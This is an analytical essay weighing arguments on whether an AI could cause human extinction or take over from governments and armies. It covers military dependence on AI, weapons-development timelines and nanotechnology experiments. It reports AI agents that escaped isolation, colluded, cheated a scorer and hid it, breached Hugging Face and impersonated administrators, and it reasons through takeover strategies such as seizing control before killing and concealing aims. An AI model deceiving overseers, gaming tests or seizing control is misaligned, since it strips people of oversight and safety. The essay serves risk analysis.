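- It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must be able to keep going without humans to maintain it.

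Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

An AI's ability to hunt for survivors clearly depends a great deal on whether it could run without human workers, which is a large question of its own. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Even if production never grew, there would be 18 million robots by the middle of 2030, when the plague strikes. That is more than 20 for each of the 820,000 survivors, or about one for every eight square kilometres of land on Earth. The AI in this scenario would therefore at least have machines to search with, unlike one that had just escaped from a laboratory.

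An AI might be able to take over some robots. According to another RAND paper, millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The robots would still need charging and spare parts, so they would help an AI much more in the first days of an attack than a year later.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) argue that humans could go extinct without anyone intending it. In one such scenario, robots gradually take over the economy and then politics. Solar panels and other equipment for machines become more profitable than farms. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of agriculture, or die from other side effects of the machine economy. This scenario could happen by accident, even if Vermeer is right that none of his team's three scenarios could.

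The starvation scenario also has weaknesses as an account of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, but people who live by hunting and fishing could survive after the farms fail. To kill them too, the machines would have to spoil the places where they hunt and fish. More importantly, the humans in this scenario have already lost their economic and political power when the starvation begins. An AI that still had to overcome human opposition could hardly starve everyone by accident.

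### Technologies that RAND did not study

A month after the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In the observatory's view, the researchers were trying to predict the thinking and actions of something vastly smarter than themselves.

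Three examples can't show that no scenario exists. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse it. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet may well be the greatest direct risk of extinction, but the observatory doesn't describe one, and a reader commented under its reply that a concrete example would have helped. The same impasse arises whenever someone appeals to a plan nobody can imagine.

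Even if an AI used an unknown technology, its reach would depend on how the harm spread. Distance protects people from weapons that someone has to deliver to each place and from diseases that spread through human contact, but not from a change in the air, climate or sunlight that would affect everyone. RAND's greenhouse gases and the boiling oceans at the end of the Sable story are both examples of such a change. Beckstead similarly thinks refuges would be of little use against very long-term damage to the environment.

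So the claim that no tool could reach everyone is probably false, perhaps even for tools based on chemistry that people already understand. But the greenhouse scenario takes a huge industrial effort that would be hard to hide. An AI would have to keep it secret or be in a position where it didn't matter who noticed. Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario avoids this difficulty only because its machines copy themselves and spread through the atmosphere, so a few would be enough to start with. Isolation would be no defence against such machines, so critics have good reason to concentrate on whether an AI could develop them.

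### Control first, extinction later

The observatory's main reply is that a conqueror seldom needs to kill everybody. It writes that after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, all nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered because they considered further resistance pointless. The deaths amounted to about 0.01% of the population. An AI could take control in the same way, by showing its strength and disabling enough of its opponents. The observatory adds that an AI might also manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they didn't resist, or hire them with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause human extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

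In the discussion under the reply, one reader accused the observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction. The observatory answered that extinction becomes easier once humans have lost control. Whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill the others, as the perpetrators of past genocides did with very simple technology. An AI that stayed in control would also not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

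The observatory has the stronger argument. RAND's hypothesis has no deadline, so a scenario in which an AI takes power and kills everyone fifty years later counts against it as much as one in which everyone dies in a week. Taking power first would also remove most of the obstacles RAND found. The AI could make greenhouse gases openly because nobody could stop it. It could keep its factories and power stations running while it prepared, and learn where people lived before harming any of them.

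The Rotterdam example is less helpful for explaining how an AI would get control. Killing the same share of the world's population as the bombing killed of the Dutch population would mean about a million deaths. Covid-19 killed several times as many, and no government surrendered. The Dutch gave in because a German army was already in their country and German bombers could destroy another city the next day. The deaths mattered because they made that threat believable. The example shows that an attacker with overwhelming military power can win while killing relatively few people, but an AI would first have to acquire that power, either by defeating armies or by getting people to hand over control of them.

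The German occupation also ended after five years, because Germany had not conquered all its enemies. An AI that planned to take its time killing everyone would need lasting control almost everywhere. A surviving rival, whether a government or another AI, could use the delay to fight back. Overlooking an uncontacted people in a forest would not matter much, since they would be no threat to the AI's rule.

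The observatory's reply defends the claim that an AI could eventually cause extinction, but not the claim that one could kill everyone in a single attack. This is a large concession about speed, though it barely weakens *AI 2027* or the Sable story. The reply doesn't support Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, in which takeover and extinction are a single event.

The limits on an AI's reach are therefore a strong argument against extinction as a *method* of takeover. An AI that attacked before it controlled the world's industry would probably leave survivors, and it might stop running before they died. A clever AI would see this and wait. The delay would save people only if they used it to discover the AI's plans or to make themselves harder to overpower.

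These limits also matter for any forecast with a date. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade, in which an AI would have to take control and then either track down the last isolated communities or make the planet uninhabitable. A prediction that a takeover would eventually end in extinction can allow the AI a century after it takes control.

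## Whether an AI could overpower governments and armies

An AI that tried to take control before killing everyone would have to overcome governments and armies, which have far more weapons, buildings and people than any AI has today. Toby Walsh thinks some scenarios ignore this. In an article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, he says the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that the AI's factories would need planning permission, interest groups would sue, and activists would block the bulldozers.

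Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, argues the opposite, that AIs could win a literal war against the combined forces of the world. The disagreement matters because, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out, the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If they couldn't, an AI would have a harder choice about whether to try, because it could lose everything if it failed.

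Walsh is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, since a brilliant prisoner is still in prison. But planning law is a poor example of what would hold an AI back. A court can stop a bulldozer only because the police will arrest a driver who ignores the ruling, so the legal obstacles Walsh describes depend on the government's physical force. They would disappear if the AI controlled that force, or if the government wanted the factories. In *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments both set up special economic zones for them.

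Hard power is control through physical force rather than persuasion, money or law. An AI could break into computers and influence people long before it had hard power. Breaking into a computer gives it hard power only if the computer operates weapons, or holds money or secrets that can sway the people who operate them. Influencing people gives it hard power only if armed people keep doing what the AI wants even when others try to stop them.

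### What the break-ins of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking exercises. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, helped investigate an attack that some of them made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra (2026) recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

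The agents were trying to pass a test. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), Cotra explained that perhaps 30–40% of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and that OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when a task looked hopeless. Within four hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a method of cheating that worked on every exercise. They spent the next five days looking for ways to hide the cheating from the automated scorer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about the scorer.

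*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments. According to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), a later group of agents took over part of OpenAI itself while the staff were largely unaware of how far it had gone. The OpenAI incident is the most worrying of these for takeover scenarios, because an AI that controlled its developer's computers could interfere with the training of its successors.

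In a statement that Malwarebytes quotes, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier.

The agents did not gain lasting control over Hugging Face, however. SANS's *SEC536*, a description of a security course, says the intrusion lasted about four days and that Hugging Face detected and contained it before OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. People still had physical control of the machines, so they could erase whatever the agents had done.

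This doesn't show that the agents would have failed to seize anything physical, because they weren't trying to. But their success at hacking is weak evidence about whether they could fight an army, because passing the early stages of a plan is good evidence about the later ones only if both need similar abilities. The incidents are strong evidence that AIs could escape, steal computing power and interfere with an AI company's research, but much weaker evidence that they could hold a military base. Cotra's "50%" is also hard to interpret, because half of the steps may involve much less than half of the difficulty.

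### Recruiting people

An AI without robots would need people to do its physical work, and James Fodor argued in 2022 that it would struggle to recruit and manage them. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler gained their followers largely through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and Fodor thought it unclear how an AI could inspire such loyalty through text or video. It could hire a human frontman, but then it would depend on him. It could also use bribes and threats, but Fodor thought successful leaders had not won obedience mainly by those means.

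Governments could also freeze the AI's accounts, and if it acquired territory to avoid this, they could blockade it. Fodor's example was Vladimir Putin, who has an entire country and still has great trouble imposing his will on his neighbours. An AI would have to work hard just to become as powerful as Putin. But sanctions have not removed Putin, so the example also suggests that economic pressure works poorly against someone who already has an army.

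Fodor also doubted that an AI would learn to manipulate people, since he saw no obvious reason for anyone to train it to. Later evidence has weakened this part of his argument. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to help one another with tasks, and posed as one of its administrators. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Moody dislikes the word "rogue", which he thinks makes software sound too human, but he calls the impersonation worrying. Still, ordinary fraudsters practise this kind of petty deception every day, and tricking a stranger once is much easier than commanding thousands of people for years, especially after some of them discover that they work for an AI.

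Since 2022 it has also become clear that AIs can recruit each other. Cotra found that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, and that they pressed one another to do the same. An AI with thousands of cooperative copies would still need human followers to load missiles, but not for planning, research or accounting.

The main gap in Fodor's argument is that an AI may not need followers of its own. Most soldiers obey a general because of his office rather than his charisma, and they will obey his successor too. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* uses this by advising people who already command armies. Freezing Agent-5's accounts would achieve nothing, and a government that blockaded it would cut off work its own economy depended on. Fodor's objection is much stronger against an AI like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which spends its early months in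 hiding with stolen money and hired helpers.

An AI adviser loses its power when people stop listening to it. Leaders might get a second opinion, perhaps from another AI that checks for manipulation. The scenarios therefore need a reason why governments couldn't ignore their AI advisers even if they became suspicious.

### How dependence could lead to force

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many security flaws in software that developers need AI to fix them in time. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone in the world, people might need drone police forces to stop them. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI, because other countries' militaries would be using it too.

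Developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so the AIs that run the American and Chinese armed forces could both be misaligned. They might then cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*.

In her August post, she explains how this could start inside an AI company. As the company hands more work to its AI agents, they could come to control its operations and the development of later AIs. By then, governments and militaries might depend completely on those systems, "making it possible to seize hard power". In this account, each government buys the systems to protect itself against its rivals, without anyone deciding to put an AI in charge.

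Cotra thinks such dependence would be dangerous even if the AIs were perfectly obedient. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could soon have far more powerful systems than anyone else. The government would have to rely on this one supplier, or the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would need to verify both. Linch, a commenter under the post, thinks it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, which it could do at present because it has soldiers and they don't.

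### Steckler's objections

Jake Steckler disputes the last step of Cotra's account. He is a research scholar at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, and a former aviation officer in the US Army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, agrees that escaping agents "warrant serious concern" but doubts that they are the forerunners of a military takeover. The AI would have to want one, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armies, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it. He sees three ways in which it might try:

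- It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
- It could manufacture its own weapons, in which case the outcome would depend heavily on how quickly it could build factories.
- It could threaten, extort or persuade leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

Steckler begins his case against the first of these with the American military, which has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is locked up, is not connected to the internet and needs people to operate it. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid.

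This is a strong argument against any story in which AIs gain military power just by hacking. It doesn't refute Cotra, who describes a later military that has rebuilt itself around AI. Steckler answers that the rebuilding would take far too long. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

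*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines the delays in more detail and describes eight kinds of barrier. Some are technical, such as the limited computing power that a small drone can carry. Others involve military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, oversight and fitting new systems together. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and Steckler expects changing how it fights to be harder.

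He also argues that today's "AI-enabled" drones are much less independent than the name suggests. Most have human pilots and use narrow AI, and somebody still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes one exception, a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that had flown beyond their operators' control. Their software guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them.

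Drones like these are frightening, but they might be hard for an AI to hijack. A drone that doesn't accept commands in flight, even from its own operators, probably won't accept them from an intruder, so the AI would have to corrupt its software beforehand. Former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. This shows that commanders will let machines use force, but not that they will let one general-purpose AI run all the machines.

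Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle. He thinks the worst scenarios are improbable because so many unlikely events would have to happen together, and because the delays would give the world time to notice the danger. This argument works only if no single event could weaken many of the obstacles at once, and his Carnegie paper describes one that could. A total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers, though some technical and industrial problems would remain, and the war might end before the new weapons were ready. *AI 2027* has an arms race instead of a war, and the two AIs deliberately inflame it.

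Having time to notice the danger also helps only if there are visible signs of it. If the AIs served the armed forces well for ten years while hiding their aims, people would probably trust them more by the end.

Steckler adds that dramatic takeover stories could be counterproductive, because officials are likely to dismiss them. He would prefer campaigners to focus on poorly controlled military AI, since many of the same safeguards would help against both dangers. That may be good political advice, but officials could dismiss a scenario that is true.

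### What armies are already handing over

Drones are among the hardest things to automate, as Steckler's paper says, and software is simpler to build and spread. An AI might therefore become essential to how an army makes decisions long before it could operate many of the weapons. Steckler says this has already begun in the American military, which uses a targeting system called Maven. An official told a journalist that image recognition had increased the number of targets Maven processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude had raised this to 5,000.

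Spending ten minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take more than a hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts. The American military could easily provide them. But commanders who wanted speed would be tempted to spend less time on each target, and the checks might become a formality. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of AI into many more parts of military operations, rather than autonomous weapons as such.

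AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that no political leader would surrender a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. That seems likely, but an AI that supplied the facts wouldn't have to overrule anyone's judgement. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made this up. Johnstone (2026), citing CNN's report in *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers*, writes that planes were apparently already in the air when people discovered the error. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsdays to pay attention to this real one.

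The ship incident was a mistake, but it shows that software can set armed forces in motion without controlling any weapons. Such influence may not last, because people can catch the error in time, as they did here. They would be much less likely to catch a deliberate deception if the same AI, or several cooperating AIs, also handled all the other intelligence.

How far this will go depends partly on whether AI wins wars. Cotra's argument holds only if military AI becomes so useful that an army without it would lose. Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the US Army War College, call the rise of "empowered military AI" inevitable. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that one reason to expect large advantages from military AI is that a swarm of robots could coordinate perfectly, while no human commander could directly give orders to 10,000 soldiers.

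The war in Iran gives less support to this view. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but Steckler writes that the faster targeting did not lead to strategic success. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, agrees that air power failed there even with AI's help. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) offers the general explanation that commercial AI works well in orderly institutions, while war is anarchic. This evidence is about AI that helps people fight in familiar ways, so it can't rule out that a superintelligence would do much better. But armies buy what seems to work, so they will have less reason to rely entirely on AI if it keeps producing longer lists of targets without victories.

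MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* objects to the habit of looking for a plausible story in which things go well. It recommends imagining the present continuing, without convenient miracles, and asking what people will actually do. Applied to Steckler's argument, this method supports both sides. Governments are already eagerly adopting AI, but slow procurement and officers who distrust new equipment are also part of the present, so expecting them to persist doesn't require a miracle.

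### Refusing orders and giving them

Even complete dependence on AI wouldn't automatically put an AI in command. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* addresses separately what must be true for humans to lose power when AIs gain it. Suppose every AI in the American military stopped working on the same day. The generals would lose most of their intelligence and logistics, but their soldiers would still have rifles and could walk into the data centres. The AIs could cripple the army this way, at least for a while, but they still couldn't use it themselves.

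To use military force, the AI would need machines that could fight without people, or people who followed its orders. Forged orders might work for a few hours but would be much less likely to work for months, particularly if they required soldiers to protect data centres from their own government. The AI would have less difficulty if a rival were about to invade. A government that can't defend itself without its AI may prefer to give in to the AI's demands, and if the rival's AI is part of the same conspiracy, the two AIs can maintain the threat of invasion for as long as they want.

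An AI might also succeed without beating the army. People who stage coups rarely have more troops than the government, and they usually need most of the armed forces to stay in their barracks. Similarly, in Steckler's third possibility, leaders order their forces to stand down. He suggests that control of something as powerful as America's nuclear arsenal might make resistance seem too dangerous. His locked-up helicopters and tanks would not help in that case, because nobody would give the order to use them.

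In *AI 2027* nobody gives that order, because both governments approve of the factories that make the AI's robots. The scenario avoids most of Steckler's objections to stealing an arsenal, but only by assuming the AI could build a new one within about two years.

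## How fast weapons and factories could be developed

Some critics doubt that an AI could build an arsenal in two years, because new weapons and the factories that make them need experiments, materials, precision equipment and practice. No amount of thinking can eliminate the time these take. Years of preparation in many laboratories would also tend to attract attention. These critics conclude that an AI whose takeover depends on new weapons cannot win both quickly and in secret.

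This conclusion still allows a fast takeover in the open or a slow one in secret. It counts most against Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, which requires both speed and secrecy. In *AI 2027*, governments openly help build the factories, and the AI hides only their purpose.

### Fighter jets and bomber factories

In the same 2022 essay in which he doubted that an AI could recruit followers, James Fodor argued that even an AI would need years to design and build a working nanofactory, a factory that assembles things molecule by molecule. He thought people hired over the internet could not put one together in a few months, however clever the AI employing them. He inferred this from other complex projects. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs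 billions of dollars, and a chip takes years to get from design to manufacture.

These projects may have taken longer than necessary. The F-35 programme had to satisfy three American armed services and several foreign governments, and no country urgently needed the plane for a war. In 1940, North American Aviation finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang, without an engine, about a hundred days after getting the order. A Mustang is far simpler than an F-35, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the F-35's fifteen years was due to bureaucracy. But the fastest project of a given kind is a better guide to the physical limits than a typical one, and even the fastest may have included some avoidable delay.

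Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives another wartime example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and existing plants and staff. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all of these, because investors would rush to fund it, governments would fear falling behind China, and an AI company could buy car factories. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

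*AI 2027* then assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what the officials of the 1940s did in three. Alexander is sceptical of this, though he says his objection rests only on "vague heuristics" and that his co-authors have researched the question carefully. Willow Run made a bomber that another company had already designed and flown. It is good evidence that factories can expand quickly once people know what to make, but little evidence of how quickly anyone could invent the product.

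The schedule in *AI 2027* depends heavily on existing factories. Going from a thousand robots a month to a million takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at the rate of one doubling a year that *AI 2027* gives for a robot economy on its own. The scenario reaches a million a month by the end of 2028 only because the human economy supplies money, parts, buildings and, at first, workers.

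Defenders also point to learning curves. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the fall is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost per unit by almost 90%. Robots might improve faster, because they could all copy what one of them had learned. But the gains in a learning curve come from making things, so it supports Fodor's claim that practice is necessary, even if it suggests that an AI could get the practice sooner.

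### If thinking took no time

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast.

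The same arithmetic applies to a weapons project. Suppose it would take human researchers ten years, and they would spend half of that time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take five years. In general, if a project takes T years, a share w of it is waiting, thinking becomes s times faster and experiments become p times faster, the new length is

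T × [(1 − w)/s + w/p].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project's original time, faster thinking alone can't speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/w. When half the time is spent waiting, the limit is a factor of two. Even if waiting takes up a tenth of the time, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project less than ten times as fast.

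So far this favours the critics, but it assumes that the AI would run the same experiments one after another, as people would have done. If Anyone Builds It replies that a more intelligent researcher would learn more from each experiment, choose faster ones and run more of them at once. Suppose these improvements together cut the waiting to a quarter:

| Share of a ten-year project spent waiting | Years left if thinking is free | Years left if waiting also falls to a quarter |
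|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |

How much the waiting could be shortened depends on how many experiments need the results of earlier ones. Suppose the five years of waiting consist of sixty experiments that take a month each. If none depends on another, sixty laboratories could finish them all in a month. If they fall into twelve equal rounds, each designed using the results of the last, they take a year, and a thousand laboratories would be no faster than five. If every experiment depends on the one before, they still take five years. An AI with better theories might need six rounds instead of twelve. Running the experiments in parallel would still require building any laboratories that don't already exist.

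Fodor's figures for the F-35 and the aircraft carrier don't separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting, or show how many rounds of testing were unavoidable, so we can't use them to tell how much time an AI would save. More broadly, he points out that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, apparently without much effect on the rate of scientific or economic progress. This suggests that adding researchers does little to remove whatever holds science back. But those researchers were ordinary people who had to spend years learning their subjects and persuading one another, unlike a million copies of the best scientist who could share everything they knew.

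AI research is a closer comparison, since its experiments also take time. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if thirty digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought thirty times as fast. They expected that even with 900 times as much intellectual labour, the time and computing power that experiments need would hold up their companies. They also thought the copies could probably learn much more from the same computing power.

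*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about speed. It argues there is a good chance this bottleneck wouldn't matter until late in the process, partly because thought can probably replace experimental resources more easily in AI research than in other fields. If that is right, an AI could become far more intelligent within months while its weapons research moved at a much more ordinary pace.

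In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes superintelligent inside data centres, where factories and regulations can't slow it down, and only then turns to the physical world. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) also separates superintelligence from control of the physical world. To meet its standard for superintelligence, an AI must be able to achieve a century of technological progress in one year if it has independent control of resources such as laboratories and factories. An AI could meet this standard and still make very little progress on weapons while confined to somebody else's computers.

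### The diamond experiments

The most detailed test of the objection concerns the machines that Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria" in his 2022 scenario. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the blogger titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, looked into what scientists had actually achieved. The phrase appears to be Yudkowsky's own, but the machines resemble those in a real line of research that grew out of the work of the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed factories far too small to see, which would use mechanical arms to assemble materials molecule by molecule and could build copies of themselves.

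In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a nanofactory from diamond-like materials, and hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. One basic task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a tiny tool, put them on a diamond surface and take the tool away. The tool can't grip single atoms, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and tearing your hand away.

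In the group's simulations, the atoms readily attached to the surface, but pulling the tool back was more likely to rip them off than to leave them there. The simulated tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. A later paper from the group reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

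The only experimental team to join the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got as far as testing the tool. Moriarty told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface. The tip of the microscope kept losing its shape, and the researchers had to move it to a metal sample to repair it and then back to the diamond. They gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where they operated a mechanical switch made of atoms. They couldn't use the theorists' careful work on tools for diamond, because nobody could see the surface well enough to know whether a tool had worked.

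According to titotal, better simulation would not remove the need for experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this complicated, so physicists use approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI that relied on these approximations would make mistakes and have to find them by experiment. At the current pace of research, titotal guessed, such nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all.

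Exact modelling is impossible, but engineers seldom need exact solutions. They can build a working bomb without calculating where each atom will end up. An AI could look for designs that work even when its predictions are slightly wrong, and it could avoid materials that behave unpredictably. Moriarty's experience is better evidence for the critics, because a practical problem that the simulations didn't cover delayed his team. An AI would presumably foresee more of these problems than people do, but it would have to foresee nearly all of them to succeed within a few rounds of experiments. The Sable story allows about a week of experiments before the first molecular factories, which is about seven rounds if each takes a day.

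Yudkowsky's plan also starts with proteins rather than diamond. Living cells already build complex machinery from proteins and copy themselves, so at least this kind of nanotechnology is possible. Researchers have folded DNA into containers and used one such device against tumours in mice. titotal finds this work the most promising, but doubts that protein machines would help much with the next stage, because they wouldn't stop two diamond tools from sticking together. An AI could skip that stage if protein machines were dangerous enough on their own. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal stressed that he had examined only one proposed method and had not claimed to refute AI risk as a whole.

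### A million superintelligences and a nation of servants

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He put the chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" at about 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at 5%. He expected brilliant ideas to be plentiful, so progress would depend on computing power or experimental data. He argued that humans had done so few of the relevant experiments and calculations that a million superintelligences might be able to do thousands of times as many.

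titotal answered that the AIs would face a dilemma. If they employed people in laboratories, the work would go at a human pace. If they wanted to do without people, they would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years, but not more than a few. He also thought that people who merely carried out an AI's instructions need not slow it down much.

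Some laboratory work would speed up under such direction. An AI could decide what to do next as soon as a result came in, keep the equipment busy day and night, and notice mistakes that a tired researcher would miss. It couldn't make cells grow or deliveries arrive any faster. So both men could be right about different experiments, but neither had much evidence for his numbers. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made his up, and said that as far as he could tell titotal had done the same.

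Kokotajlo's estimates assumed that the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". He said he had not claimed they would work in secret, which would probably be much harder. titotal asked whether nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world. Kokotajlo's reply defends fast development by giving up secrecy, and an AI that already rules a nation has completed a large part of its takeover. The reply is a good defence of the late stages of *AI 2027*, but a much weaker defence of the 2022 scenario, in which the AI starts with an internet connection and one person who mixes some chemicals.

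### Proofs and proteins

Since that exchange, AI has become good enough to test some of these claims. Mathematics is the clearest case of research that needs no laboratory. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them because of a sign error.

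These results are evidence against the view that only humans can supply the ideas. They provide little evidence about weapons, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for physical experiments, so w in the formula above is close to zero. Even the mistake wasted only a day and three papers, whereas a nanofactory with a comparable design mistake might not work, and its builders would have to find out why.

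Protein design requires both reasoning and laboratory testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

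The model did much better when it started from a working design. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. 凤凰网 also notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI replies that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers select the designs and what they count as binding, so the two figures may not be comparable.

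Researchers can make quick progress even when 89% of their designs fail, as long as tests are cheap and can run at the same time, as these can. The failure rate seems to support the critics strongly, since an AI that understood proteins perfectly would not need to test 322 of them. But if every design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing thirty would give a 97% chance that at least one worked. A machine that needed ten new parts of this kind would take 300 tests, and the chance of finding a working version of every part in a single round would be about 73%.

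Specialised models may already need fewer tests. *Latent-X* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on every target tested for one class of molecule, small ring-shaped chains of amino acids, with 30 to 100 designs tested per target. If this happened throughout biology, experiments would serve to confirm designs instead of finding them, and the rounds of testing that the critics' argument relies on would mostly disappear.

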